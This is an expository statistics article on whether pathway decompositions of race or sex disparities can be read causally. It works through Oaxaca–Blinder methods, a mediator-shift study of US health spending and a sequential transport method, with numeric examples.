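# Whether a pathway decomposition of a group disparity can be read causally when race or sex cannot be intervened on

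## Group gaps, pathways and what it means to explain a gap

A group disparity is a difference in an outcome between two groups. For example, men earn more per hour than women on average, and health care spending in the United States is higher for White adults than for Hispanic adults. Researchers in economics, demography, sociology and epidemiology often split such a gap into parts, one for each variable that might lie between group and outcome, such as schooling or insurance, and one for whatever remains. This is called decomposition, or pathway decomposition when the parts stand for routes from group to outcome. Ou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, divided American spending gaps this way among socioeconomic status, insurance access, health behaviours and health status. Socioeconomic status and health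 status accounted for the most and health behaviours for very little. Part of the gap remained, especially in comparisons that included White people.

Statements about the parts of a gap tend to sound causal, but the causal reading can be false even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, if 4 dollars of a pay gap "run through" schooling, readers may naturally take this to mean that being a woman, or being Black, costs a person 4 dollars by way of schooling.

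### The terms

The attribute, written A (or sometimes R or G), is the variable that defines the groups, such as race or sex. The outcome, Y, is what the groups differ in. A mediator, M, comes after the attribute and before the outcome, as schooling comes after a person's sex and before their wage. Covariates are other measured characteristics, such as age or region, on which a researcher wants the groups to be comparable. A confounder is a common cause of two variables whose relation is being studied. Parental wealth makes both a degree and a high salary more likely, so it confounds the relation between degrees and salaries.

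These roles are partly the researcher's choice. Ou and colleagues treat family poverty as a covariate that stands in for early-life conditions, and adult income as one of the mediators. They define the total disparity as the gap that would appear if both groups had the same covariates, so the total they decompose excludes any part of the raw gap associated with family poverty. Treating family poverty as a mediator would give a different total.

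A causal graph represents such assumptions with points for variables and arrows for direct causal influences, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. The usual graph for mediation has arrows from A to M, from M to Y, and directly from A to Y. Causal modelling of this kind goes back largely to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Both the arrows and the missing arrows are the researcher's assumptions, though the missing ones are easier to overlook.

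### Seeing and setting

Suppose wages are 30 an hour in manufacturing and 20 in retail, whether or not a worker belongs to a union, and that 80% of union members but only 30% of other workers are in manufacturing. Members then average 28 and non-members 23. A statistician who knows only that a worker is a member should guess 28. But enrolling every worker in a union would change nobody's pay, because membership affects neither wages nor where people work. The gap of 5 comes entirely from the larger share of members in manufacturing. If Y is pay and A = 1 means membership, E[Y | A = 1] is the average among actual members, and E[Y | do(A = 1)] is the average if everyone were made a member.

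Potential outcomes are another way to write the same distinction. Each person has a wage Y₁ that they would earn as a member and a wage Y₀ that they would earn otherwise, and nobody observes both for the same person at the same time. The average effect of membership across the whole population is E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]. Didden (2024), in *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*, explains that E[Y₁] generally differs from E[Y | A = 1] because the first is a mean over the whole population in a hypothetical scenario, while the second is a mean over the people who are actually in the group. If a coin toss decided who joined, the two would be equal apart from chance. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, list potential outcomes, causal graphs and structural equation models as the three major frameworks for posing causal questions.

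### Splitting a gap of 9.2

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two populations' rates, such as their death rates, into two parts, one from differences in the populations' make-up and the other from differences in their rates within each category. The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version for wages in 1973. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) reports that neither knew of the other's work or of Kitagawa's. The name "Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition" has caught on for the whole family of methods, and most uses date from after 2020. Oaxaca and Sierminska object that no canonical method of that name exists. They describe Kitagawa's method as a special case of the regression method, with a yes-or-no outcome and predictors that sort people into categories.

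A made-up case with one mediator shows how a pathway decomposition works. Let Y be hourly pay, and let M = 1 if a person has a degree.

| | Share with a degree | Mean pay without a degree | Mean pay with a degree | Mean pay overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Group 1 | 60% | 14 | 26 | 21.2 |

The overall mean, a weighted average, is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 for group 0 and 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 26 = 21.2 for group 1, so the gap is 9.2.

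We can turn group 0 into group 1 in two steps. First, we change the mediator distribution so that 60% have degrees, but keep group 0's pay at each level. The mean becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16, an increase of 4.0. Then we switch to group 1's pay levels, which raises the mean by another 5.2. With this order, we attribute 4.0 of the gap to the mediator and 5.2 to everything else.

The order of these steps is arbitrary. If we swap the pay levels first, with degrees still at 20%, the mean becomes 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 26 = 16.4, a rise of 4.4. Raising the share of degrees to 60% then adds 4.8. With the same data, the mediator now accounts for 52% of the gap instead of 43%.

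A degree is associated with 10 more units of pay in group 0 and 12 more in group 1, and the share of people with a degree differs by 40 percentage points between the groups. Multiplying that difference by group 0's pay premium gives 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, while using group 1's premium gives 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. Both answers are right, and they would be equal if the premium were the same in both groups. Economists call the choice between premiums an index number problem, after the similar question of whether to measure inflation with last year's shopping basket or this year's.

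The disputed 0.8 exists only because the groups differ in both the mediator and pay levels. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, sets out a threefold version that reports it separately as an interaction. Here, that version assigns 4.0 to the mediator, 4.4 to pay levels and 0.8 to the interaction. Kitagawa instead averaged the two groups' weights, which splits the 0.8 equally and gives 4.4 for the mediator and 4.8 for pay levels.

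Another popular option is to take the premium from a single regression on everybody, but Jann found that this can overstate the mediator's part if the regression ignores group membership. If the two groups in the example are equally large, such a regression puts the degree premium at about 13.2, which is higher than in either group. People with degrees come mostly from the better-paid group, so the estimated premium includes some of the pay difference between the groups. The mediator's part rises to 5.3. Jann wrote of the same mistake with wages that "the difference in wages between men and women is explained by sex". Adding an indicator for group, as Jann recommends, lowers the premium to 11.2 and the mediator's part to 4.5.

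The "rest" is even harder to divide. With 4.0 attributed to the mediator, the remaining 5.2 consists of 4.0 from the difference in pay without a degree and 1.2 from the difference in what a degree adds. If the variable is recoded so that 1 means *no* degree, the same 5.2 becomes 6.0 and −0.8, so the contribution of "returns to education" changes sign. Jann gives the general result that this part of the split is meaningful only for variables with a natural zero.

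In *Decomposing mental health inequities*, Herrera, Migali and Mateus (2026) compare ethnic minority women with the rest of the adult population in the United Kingdom and argue that recoding a yes-or-no predictor leaves its contribution unchanged. This is true of the explained part but not of the unexplained part, as the degree example shows. Their explained share also varies a good deal more than it would from the order of steps alone. On one of their two mental health scales, it ranged from 38% to 91% of the gap across the sensitivity analyses, which varied, for example, the income measure and the treatment of missing answers.

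### Why the numbers settle nothing about causes

Two different causal stories could produce the table above. In the first, degrees raise pay. If a scholarship programme raised group 0's share of graduates from 20% to 60%, and the new graduates gained as much as the table suggests, group 0's mean pay would rise from 12 to 16. In the second, degrees have no effect on pay, and family wealth determines both who gets a degree and who is well paid. The 20% of group 0 from wealthy families take degrees and earn 20 because of their families' connections, while everyone else in the group earns 10. The same programme would then produce more graduates but leave the mean at 12. The table is the same in both cases, so every decomposition of it is also the same.

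Yu and Elwert (2024) point out in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* that these decompositions consist of regression coefficients and are not designed to answer causal questions. They say a causal reading requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome among people in the same group with the same covariates, and that the regressions have the correct form. Even then, the result concerns the mediator's effect and does not show whether being in group 1 has an effect of its own.

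The word "explained" makes all this harder to see, because people used to regression associate it with adding predictors to account for more of the variation between individuals. Kitagawa cautioned against this parallel in 1955, writing that a difference between two rates is "not the equivalent of a concept like total variance" (quoted in Oaxaca and Sierminska 2023, *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives an example: race may well predict whether a person is poor, while changes in racial make-up explain hardly any of the change in the poverty rate between two years. A variable can strongly predict individual outcomes and still contribute nothing to a gap if it has the same distribution in both groups. Contributions can also be negative, or exceed 100%, when some components widen the gap and others narrow it.

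Many studies of wages treat the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination, but as Jann notes, it also reflects every difference between the groups that the researcher did not measure. The explained part, 4.0, can also include discrimination if employers or schools kept group 0 from getting degrees.

### Three readings of one number

The earlier 4.0 can be read in three ways. On the *descriptive reading*, it describes a difference between the observed distributions, namely how much group 0's mean rises when the group is reweighted to match group 1's share of degrees. On the *attribute reading*, it is the part of the effect of belonging to group 1 rather than group 0 that arises because membership changes who gets a degree. On the *mediator reading*, it is how much the gap would shrink if somebody raised group 0's share of degrees to that of group 1.

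Herrera and colleagues take the descriptive reading, calling their split "an accounting partition of a mean difference, not a causal path model". *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) does the same for race with a newer method, calling its output a "distributional pathway decomposition" unless further assumptions hold. The attribute reading belongs to causal mediation analysis, which usually formalizes it as two quantities, the natural direct and indirect effects.

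Sudharsanan and Bijlsma (2021), in *Causal decomposition of population health differences using Monte Carlo integration*, illustrate the mediator reading, whose formal version is called disparity reduction. They asked how much smaller the difference in mortality between South Korean men and women would be if men smoked only as much as women do, and estimated that smoking accounts for 27% of men's disadvantage from age 50 on. They present this as a simplified teaching example. The calculation requires an effect of smoking on death, but no effect of sex on anything. Sudharsanan and Bijlsma count it as an advantage that they don't have to settle whether a characteristic such as race has effects that anyone could estimate.

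Didden distinguishes more finely among the causal questions about a single pay gap. The first is how gender comes to affect pay, the second is how changing the mediators would alter the gap that gender produces, and the third is how changing them would alter the actual gap. Only the third question doesn't involve an effect of gender.

People switch from one reading to another within a paragraph. *Black Lives Matter*, a 2021 decomposition of racial inequalities in oral cancer screening, accepts that nobody can intervene on race and attributes 41% of the explained gap to education. It then concludes that this gap would close by 41% if Black people had the same level of education as others. That is the mediator reading, which assumes that education itself leads people to get screened, and a decomposition cannot establish this.

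Under the attribute reading, it is unclear what do(A = 1) would change when A is race. In the union example, we know roughly what it would mean to enrol a worker and leave the rest of that worker's life as it was. For race, the change might be to skin colour, ancestry, the family and neighbourhood a child grows up in, or only how other people classify the person, and each choice gives a different Y₁. Ou and colleagues conclude that an "effect of race" is often ill-defined for this reason. They add that even with a fixed definition, the average outcome among people observed in a group need not match the average if everyone were assigned to that group, because segregation, discrimination and the policies around them shaped both how people come to be classified by race and the circumstances their families start from.

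Confounding by family background is much less of a worry for sex than for race, because a child's sex at conception is close to random and has little to do with the parents' wealth. But changing sex at conception, changing legal sex at thirty and changing the first name on a job application are three different interventions, and we still cannot tell from a pay gap between men and women which one is meant.

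Drawing the graph does not help either. Researchers commonly put race at the top with no arrows leading into it, which looks like a claim that race shares no common causes with the variables further down. Fernandes Machado and colleagues also draw it that way, but they state that this is a notational convention, which they use because they do not model what lies upstream of race.

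## Decomposing a gap by replacing one group's distribution with another's

Ou and colleagues (*Statistics in Medicine*, May 2026) define their decomposition without do(A = 1), so they do not need to say what it would mean for race. They build every part from things a survey can record, such as how income varies among Hispanic adults of a given age and region. A decomposition is distributional if the joint distribution of the measured variables determines each part, without assumptions about what would have happened to anyone in other circumstances. Researchers still have to estimate the parts because a survey covers only a sample.

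### The formulas for one mediator

Let A = 1 stand for the advantaged group and A = 0 for the disadvantaged group, and let x be one combination of covariates, such as married women of 40 in the South. The total disparity is

Σₓ P(x) · (E[Y | A = 1, x] − E[Y | A = 0, x]).

To calculate the standardized gap, we subtract group 0's mean outcome from group 1's among people with the same covariates, then average these differences, weighting each combination of covariates by its share P(x) of the population. Standardizing matters for health care spending because the groups differ in age. In the 2009 data, the median age was 48 for White adults and 39 for Hispanic adults, and median yearly spending was $2,167 for people over 45 and $364 for everyone younger. Some of the raw gap therefore reflects age, and the standardized gap excludes that part.

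The mediator-attributable part is

Σₓ P(x) · Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, m, x] · (P(m | A = 1, x) − P(m | A = 0, x)).

As in the first step of the degree example, group 0 keeps its own mean outcome at each level m of the mediator but takes over group 1's distribution. The residual disparity is

Σₓ P(x) · Σₘ (E[Y | A = 1, m, x] − E[Y | A = 0, m, x]) · P(m | A = 1, x),

which compares the outcomes of people in the two groups who have the same mediator level and covariates, and averages over group 1's mediator distribution. The two parts add up to the total. In the degree example, which has no covariates, they are 4.0 and 5.2.

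The three formulas contain only P(x), each group's distribution of the mediator, and each group's mean outcome at each mediator level. With enough data, we could get all of these by counting and averaging. Combining group 0's outcomes with group 1's mediators gives the mean of a hypothetical population. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026) describes a simple way to construct such a population. We give each person in one group the mediator value of a randomly chosen person from the other group, then predict their outcomes with a model fitted to their own group. The change in the mean measures how strongly group differences in the mediator are associated with group differences in the outcome. Ou and colleagues do the equivalent among people with the same covariates.

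The method needs overlap between the groups. If some combination of mediator and covariates occurs in group 1 but never in group 0, the data contain no group 0 outcome for it. A regression model will still produce an estimate, but that estimate depends on the model's form.

### Several mediators in a row

Ou and colleagues use four mediators, in this order: socioeconomic status (M₁), insurance (M₂), health behaviours (M₃) and health status (M₄). We can write the joint distribution of the four as a chain of conditional distributions:

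P(m₁ | A, x) · P(m₂ | m₁, A, x) · P(m₃ | m₁, m₂, A, x) · P(m₄ | m₁, m₂, m₃, A, x).

To calculate the part of the gap for one mediator, Ou and colleagues replace that mediator's conditional distribution in group 0 with group 1's. They leave the other mediators' conditional distributions unchanged, along with group 0's mean outcome for each combination of mediators. For socioeconomic status, this means that Hispanic adults receive the incomes, schooling and jobs of White adults with the same covariates. Their insurance then changes to follow the pattern among Hispanic adults who already have such incomes and jobs, and their behaviours and health change in turn. For insurance, Hispanic adults keep their socioeconomic status and receive the coverage rates of White adults with the same socioeconomic status. In each case, the levels of later mediators can change even though their conditional distributions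 stay fixed, but Ou and colleagues sometimes write that the levels themselves stay fixed.

The decomposition also includes an outcome-attributed part, in which group 0 keeps all its mediators but has group 1's mean outcome for each combination of them. Like the unexplained part of a wage gap, it can reflect unmeasured differences as well as discrimination. Under much stronger assumptions, all of these quantities equal causal effects along particular paths from A to Y, but calculating them doesn't require those assumptions.

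These parts do not add up to the total. Consider a made-up case with two mediators, education and then insurance:

| | Share with a degree | Insured, without a degree | Insured, with a degree | Spending if uninsured | Spending if insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 50% | 90% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Group 1 | 60% | 80% | 90% | $1,500 | $3,500 |

Mean spending is $2,160 in group 0 and $3,220 in group 1, so the gap is $1,060. If group 0 had group 1's share of degrees, its insured share would rise from 58% to 74%, which adds $320 to its mean spending. If it instead had group 1's insurance rates at each level of education, the insured share would be 82%, which adds $480. Group 1's spending levels add $500. These amounts sum to $1,300, which is $240 more than the gap, because the first two changes overlap. Group 1's insurance rates are higher only for people without degrees, and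 the first change leaves fewer of them.

The sequential version in the appendix to the study does add up. It starts from group 1 and replaces the mediators one at a time with group 0's, keeping the earlier replacements. In the example, giving group 1 group 0's lower share of degrees takes away only $80, since most non-graduates in group 1 have insurance anyway. Group 0's insurance rates then take away $480 and its spending levels $500, for a total of $1,060. Education's part drops from $320 to $80 with the same data because this version assigns the whole overlap to education. In general, it assigns an interaction between two mediators to the earlier one, and an interaction between a mediator and the group's outcome levels to the mediator.

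Ou and colleagues count 2ᴷ possible contrasts for each of K mediators, because either group can supply each of the other ingredients. A single mediator has two contrasts, which were 4.0 and 4.8 in the degree example. With four mediators, each has 16.

They describe the total minus the outcome-attributed part as how much the gap would shrink if group 0 had group 1's distribution of all four mediators. This is true only if there is no interaction between the mediators and the group. In the degree example, the outcome-attributed part is 4.4, which leaves 4.8, but raising group 0's share of degrees to match group 1's would close only 4.0 of the gap. The 4.8 is what group 1 would lose if it had group 0's share of degrees.

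### The expenditure study

The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey records what American households and their insurers spend on care. Ou and colleagues analysed its data on 20,789 adults from 2009 and 19,508 from 2016, treating each year separately. They included only people who reported a single race or ethnicity, then excluded 18% of those in 2009 and 20% in 2016 because of missing answers, mostly about smoking and general health. Socioeconomic status combines income, education and employment. Insurance is measured only as whether a person had any coverage, and health behaviours cover only smoking and exercise. Health status is measured in much more detail, using body mass index, self-rated health, limitations in daily life and eleven chronic conditions.

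The distribution of so many mediators is hard to estimate directly, so Ou and colleagues instead use a series of regressions and models that predict a person's group from the mediators. *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (Zhou, 2020) developed this approach for estimating effects along paths. Ou and colleagues fit all of these models with a "super learner", which combines ten prediction methods, from linear regression to random forests, according to how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. Plugging the predictions straight into the formulas can leave a systematic error, so they estimate and correct for it using an influence function, which describes how much a small change in the data's distribution would change the final result. The corrected estimate still approaches the right value in large samples if some of the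 models are wrong, as long as certain combinations of them are right. In their simulations with 8,000 people, the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 91% to 93% of runs, so the intervals in the study may be slightly too narrow.

### What the ratios mean

Nineteen percent of people in the 2009 data had no health spending, while a few had very high spending. To keep those few from dominating the results, Ou and colleagues take the logarithm of each person's spending, but enter 0 for people who spent nothing. They apply the formulas to this new outcome and exponentiate the result, which turns differences into ratios. Ignoring covariates, the total becomes a ratio of two "scaled geometric means", each of which is the geometric mean of spending among people who spent anything, raised to the power of the share of people who did.

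This scale is unintuitive because its ratios depend on the unit of currency and can differ widely from ratios of average spending. Suppose that everyone who gets care spends $1,000, and that 90% of one group and 70% of the other get care. Average spending is then $900 and $700, a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio of scaled geometric means is 1,000^0.9 / 1,000^0.7, or about 4, when spending is measured in dollars, and 10 when it is measured in cents.

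Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, argue that researchers should not read treatment effects on such scales as percentages, because the result depends on the unit of measurement whenever the treatment changes who has a zero. The same problem applies to disparities. Ou and colleagues suggest reading a ratio of 1.20 as 20% higher typical spending after accounting for the chance of spending anything. But they estimate a White–Hispanic difference of 13.6 percentage points in that chance, so switching from dollars to cents would multiply the total ratio by 100^0.136, raising it from 3.7 to about 6.9.

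With that in mind, these are the results for 2009, with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no contribution.

| Part | White–Hispanic, one mediator at a time | White–Hispanic, sequential | White–Black, one mediator at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 1.207 (1.145–1.269) | 1.196 (1.146–1.245) | 1.045 (1.006–1.085) |
| Insurance | 1.265 (1.220–1.310) | 1.299 (1.257–1.341) | 1.011 (0.981–1.041) |
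| Health behaviours | 1.031 (0.993–1.070) | 0.923 (0.893–0.954) | 0.984 (0.962–1.005) |
| Health status | 1.274 (1.205–1.343) | 1.248 (1.192–1.303) | 1.014 (0.953–1.075) |
| Outcome-attributed | 2.071 (1.901–2.240) | 2.071 (1.901–2.240) | 1.772 (1.614–1.930) |
| Total | 3.705 (3.318–4.093) | 3.705 (3.318–4.093) | 1.901 (1.680–2.122) |

Since these are ratios, the parts of a complete decomposition should multiply to the total. The sequential ratios do, apart from rounding. The five White–Hispanic ratios in the first column multiply to about 4.15 rather than the total of 3.705, so there must be interactions. This is clearest for health behaviours, whose part is indistinguishable from 1 when Hispanic adults receive White adults' behaviours but clearly below 1 in the sequential version.

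Insurance stands out in the White–Hispanic comparison because 38% of Hispanic adults were uninsured, against 12% of White adults. The health status ratio means that Hispanic adults would spend more with White adults' distribution of health, even though Hispanic adults rated their own health lower. The four mediators account for very little of the White–Black gap. On the logarithmic scale, the outcome-attributed part, which the mediators leave unexplained, makes up 89% of the White–Black gap and 56% of the White–Hispanic one. Ou and colleagues also added satisfaction with care as a fifth mediator, which they could do only for people who had seen a doctor that year. This lowered the White–Black outcome-attributed ratio in that group from 1.615 to 1.591.

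In 2016 the White–Hispanic total was somewhat lower, at 3.371, and the White–Black total somewhat higher, at 2.084. The share of Hispanic adults without insurance had fallen to 25% by then, after the Affordable Care Act expanded coverage, yet the insurance ratio fell only from 1.265 to 1.245. Ou and colleagues point out that the difference in spending between insured and uninsured people had grown.

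Their table doesn't really support their conclusion that socioeconomic status is the dominant mediator overall. Socioeconomic status has the largest ratio of the four mediators in only one of the six group comparisons in 2009 and two in 2016. Their choice of covariates may also understate its contribution. They use family poverty as a proxy for early-life conditions, but the survey computes it from the respondent's family income, so for a 50-year-old it describes the present household more than the childhood one. Comparing only people with similar family incomes removes much of the difference in income before the decomposition starts.

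The ranking also depends on the scale. In a separate analysis of mean spending in dollars, the White–Hispanic gap for 2009 was $1,490, of which $740 was attributed to health status, $503 to insurance and only $150 to socioeconomic status. The White–Black gap was $337, with an interval from −$111 to $785, so it isn't clear on this scale that there was a gap. Ou and colleagues prefer the logarithmic scale because a few very expensive patients can sway a mean. That is a good statistical reason, but those patients also account for a large share of spending, so someone who wants to know how the money is spent would need the dollar figures.

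### What the order of the mediators contributes

An early mediator's part includes whatever follows from it through later mediators, while a late mediator's part reflects only the group differences that remain among people who match on everything earlier. In the two-mediator example, education came first and its part was $320. If we put insurance first instead, perhaps because children with coverage are healthier and finish school more often, the part for insurance is $560 and the part for education is zero, since people with the same insurance spend the same amount whatever their education. The data are the same in both cases and give no reason to prefer either order.

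Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, find the same dependence on order when they split the variance of an outcome instead of a gap between groups. Any order gives a valid identity, but the order determines each variable's share of the variance, so they treat it as part of the definition of what a researcher is estimating. When several variables have no natural order but play a similar role, they prefer to combine them into one block rather than average over all orders. Ou and colleagues similarly combine income, education and employment, so they cannot tell which of the three matters.

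Ou and colleagues rely on outside evidence for their own order. For example, people who lose their jobs often lose their insurance, and a study of Oregon's Medicaid programme found that newly insured people were more likely to quit smoking than people who stayed uninsured. Ou and colleagues accept that their data cannot confirm the order. They tried one alternative, placing health status before health behaviours, because a diagnosis may lead people to exercise more or make them unable to. In the White–Hispanic comparison for 2009, the ratio for health status changed from 1.274 to 1.291 and the ratio for behaviours from 1.031 to 1.009. The only notable change was in the Black–Asian comparison for 2016, where the ratio for behaviours went from 0.983 to 0.950 and became statistically significant.

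Swapping the last two mediators is a mild test because it cannot change the parts for socioeconomic status and insurance, or the outcome-attributed part. The formulas for those parts depend on the swapped mediators only through their joint distribution. A harder test would put health status before socioeconomic status. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that poor health can make people lose their jobs and income, but a causal graph without loops has to place one before the other, and they did not try the reverse order.

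## Sequential transport: a counterfactual profile for each person

We can use Ou and colleagues' formulas to estimate how average spending among Hispanic adults would change if they had White adults' incomes, but not what income any particular person would have. Researchers who study fair decisions often also want to know what one applicant's or defendant's record would have looked like in the other group. Fernandes Machado and colleagues address this with a method they call sequential transport. It gives every member of group 0 a counterfactual profile, which is a full set of mediator values that places the person within group 1's distribution. In principle, the group averages are the same as those from the simpler formulas, so the method's contribution is the individual profiles.

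### Matching people across groups

A transport map is a rule that moves each member of one group to a position in the other group's distribution, so that the moved group has exactly that distribution. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) compares the two distributions to piles of sand. The map specifies where each grain of the first pile must go to build the second.

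For a single numerical mediator, the usual map matches ranks:

T(m) = Q₁(F₀(m)).

Here F₀(m) is the share of group 0 with a value of m or less, and Q₁ gives the value in group 1 that corresponds to that share. If 14 years of schooling puts someone at the 84th percentile of group 0, and the 84th percentile of group 1 is 17 years, that person's counterfactual schooling is 17 years.

Many other rules reproduce group 1's distribution. We could reverse the ranks, or pair each person with a random member of group 1. De Lara and colleagues accept that random pairing fits their definition, but reject it because the new profile then doesn't depend on the old one. They prefer optimal transport, which chooses the map with the smallest average squared distance between old and new profiles. With one mediator, this is the same as matching ranks, but with several, it moves the whole profile at once and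 the matches depend on the units. For example, measuring age in months instead of years gives differences in age more weight.

Optimal transport also does not account for which mediators influence which. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) lists this as a limitation. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic combined transport with a causal graph in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, and the 2026 article applies that combination to mediation.

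### The steps

1. Put the mediators in an order in which each one comes after its parents, meaning the mediators with arrows into it. If neither of two mediators lies upstream of the other, either can go first without changing the result.
2. Move the first mediator by matching ranks across the whole groups.
3. Move each later mediator by matching ranks among similar people. We find the person's rank among members of group 0 with the same parent values, then take the value at that rank among members of group 1 who have the person's *already moved* parent values. With one parent, m₁, this is m₂* = Q₁(F₀(m₂ | m₁) | m₁*).
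4. If a mediator consists of categories, which have no ranks, first predict each person's probability of being in each category. Move this list of probabilities into group 1's distribution of such lists, then convert it back into a category.
5. Estimate the mean outcome for each profile, separately in the two groups. We can call these means μ₀(m) and μ₁(m). For a person with profile m and moved profile m*, the indirect part is μ₀(m*) − μ₀(m) and the direct part is μ₁(m*) − μ₀(m*).

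Choosing the likelier category in the conversion at the end of step 4 can distort the category shares. If every member of group 1 had a 60% chance of a felony charge and a 40% chance of a misdemeanour charge, everyone would be assigned a felony charge. Fernandes Machado and colleagues therefore also offer a version that assigns categories so that their shares match those in group 1, while changing people's probabilities as little as possible.

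### One person in numbers

In a made-up case, schooling (s, in years) influences income (w, in thousands), and the outcome is a health score. All the distributions are normal.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | mean 12, standard deviation 2 | mean 14, standard deviation 3 |
| Income at s years of schooling | mean 30 + 2(s − 12), standard deviation 4 | mean 40 + 3(s − 14), standard deviation 6 |
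| Mean health score | 20 + s + w/2 | 24 + s + w/2 |

Suppose a woman in group 0 has 14 years of schooling and an income of 32. Her schooling is one standard deviation above her group's mean, so it moves to 17 years, which is one standard deviation above group 1's mean. People in group 0 with 14 years of schooling earn 34 on average, and her income is half a standard deviation below that. People in group 1 with 17 years earn 49 on average, so her income moves to 46, which is half a standard deviation below 49. Her counterfactual profile is therefore 17 years of schooling and an income of 46.

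Group 0's outcome model predicts a score of 20 + 14 + 16 = 50 for her own profile and 20 + 17 + 23 = 60 for the new profile. Group 1's model predicts 64 for the new profile. Her indirect part is therefore 60 − 50 = 10, her direct part is 64 − 60 = 4, and her total is 14.

Her profile would change if we assumed that income comes before schooling. We would then move her income first, to 43.8, and her schooling second, to about 16.6 years, which gives an indirect part of 8.6 instead of 10. Both versions use the same data and send group 0 to the same distribution.

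The differences can be much larger. Fernandes Machado and colleagues simulated two mediators whose correlation differed between the groups. For one simulated person, they estimated an indirect part of −0.4 when they moved the first mediator before the second, and 1.4 when they reversed the order. For another, the estimated total was 4.4 with one order and 11.9 with the other, while the true average total was 4.

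### Overlap

Like the simpler formulas, the indirect part requires overlap between the groups. Fernandes Machado and colleagues state the condition with room for a small share η of exceptions:

P(M* is in the range of profiles found in group 0 | A = 0) ≥ 1 − η.

The woman in the example is close to the limit because only about 0.6% of group 0 has 17 or more years of schooling. Even a large survey might contain very few people with profiles like her new one. Fernandes Machado and colleagues recommend reporting how far each moved profile is from the nearest real member of group 0, and leaving out extreme cases if necessary.

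Their simulation shows what can happen without enough overlap. They set the direct part to 3 for everyone, but for the second simulated person, who started at the edge of group 0, the estimates ranged from 3.3 to 7.7 across five versions of transport. The estimates were probably so far off because the outcome models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and cannot follow a trend beyond the data they were fitted to.

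An error of this kind affects the two parts but not their sum, because the uncertain term, μ₀(m*), enters the indirect part with a plus sign and the direct part with a minus sign. The total is μ₁(m*) − μ₀(m), so a stable total does not show that the split is right. This fits the simulations by Fernandes Machado and colleagues. When they moved the two groups' means further apart, the estimates of the parts became less reliable, while the total stayed stable for every method except a penalized form of optimal transport.

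### Why the averages do not depend on the map

Suppose a map reproduces group 1's mediator distribution exactly. If we average μ₁(m*) over group 0, we are averaging group 1's mean outcomes over group 1's own profiles, which gives group 1's mean outcome:

E[μ₁(M*) | A = 0] = Σₘ μ₁(m) · P(m | A = 1) = E[Y | A = 1].

The average of μ₀(m) over group 0 is group 0's mean outcome, E[Y | A = 0]. The average total is the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes, which is the raw gap.

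The same substitution gives the average indirect part:

E[μ₀(M*) − μ₀(M) | A = 0] = Σₘ μ₀(m) · (P(m | A = 1) − P(m | A = 0)).

This is the mediator-attributable part from the previous section, without covariates. The formula no longer contains the map T, so random pairing and every exact map give the same average indirect part, and therefore the same average direct part.

In the degree example, raising group 0's share of graduates from 20% to 60% means giving degrees to half of its non-graduates. The mean prediction is the same whichever half we choose, because a degree raises each non-graduate's prediction from 10 to 20. The indirect part is therefore always 4.0 and the direct part 5.2. In the health example, the average indirect part is 7 and the average direct part is 4, whether schooling or income comes first.

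The graph can therefore affect only the individual profiles and how the indirect part is divided among the mediators. Getting the same averages from two different graphs of the same mediators is not evidence for either graph. As the derivation implies, Fernandes Machado and colleagues found broadly similar averages for optimal and sequential transport in 200 simulated datasets with three mediators.

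In practice, maps are rarely exact, partly because of ties. A rule that maps each value to a single new value must assign everyone with no prior offences the same value, even if matching group 1's distribution requires giving them different ones. De Lara and colleagues address this by allowing each person to have several weighted counterparts.

### Dividing the indirect part

Sequential transport moves one mediator at a time, so we can record how the prediction changes after each move. Fernandes Machado and colleagues record each change while the later mediators are still at their factual values. For the woman in the example, raising schooling to 17 years while her income stays at 32 increases her predicted score from 50 to 53. Moving her income to 46 then raises the score to 60. We therefore attribute 3 of the 10 points to schooling and 7 to income.

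Alternatively, we could let income respond to schooling as it does within group 0. People in group 0 with 17 years of schooling earn 40 on average, and half a standard deviation below that is 38. Her score would rise to 56, so we would attribute 6 points to schooling and the remaining 4 to income. On average over group 0, schooling accounts for 2 of the 7 points if we keep the factual incomes and 4 if income responds. We would also get 4 by replacing only the schooling distribution, as Ou and colleagues do for their first mediator.

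The smaller figure leaves out any effect of extra schooling on health through income, although the graph has an arrow from schooling to income. It also relies on unusual combinations of schooling and income, which make the overlap condition even harder to meet. For example, an income of 32 is two standard deviations below the average for people in group 0 with 17 years of schooling. Letting income respond to schooling is better for measuring how much of the gap runs through schooling and its consequences.

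### The COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of it in 2016, and the data have become a standard test case in research on fair algorithms. Fernandes Machado and colleagues decompose actual reoffending within two years rather than the scores.

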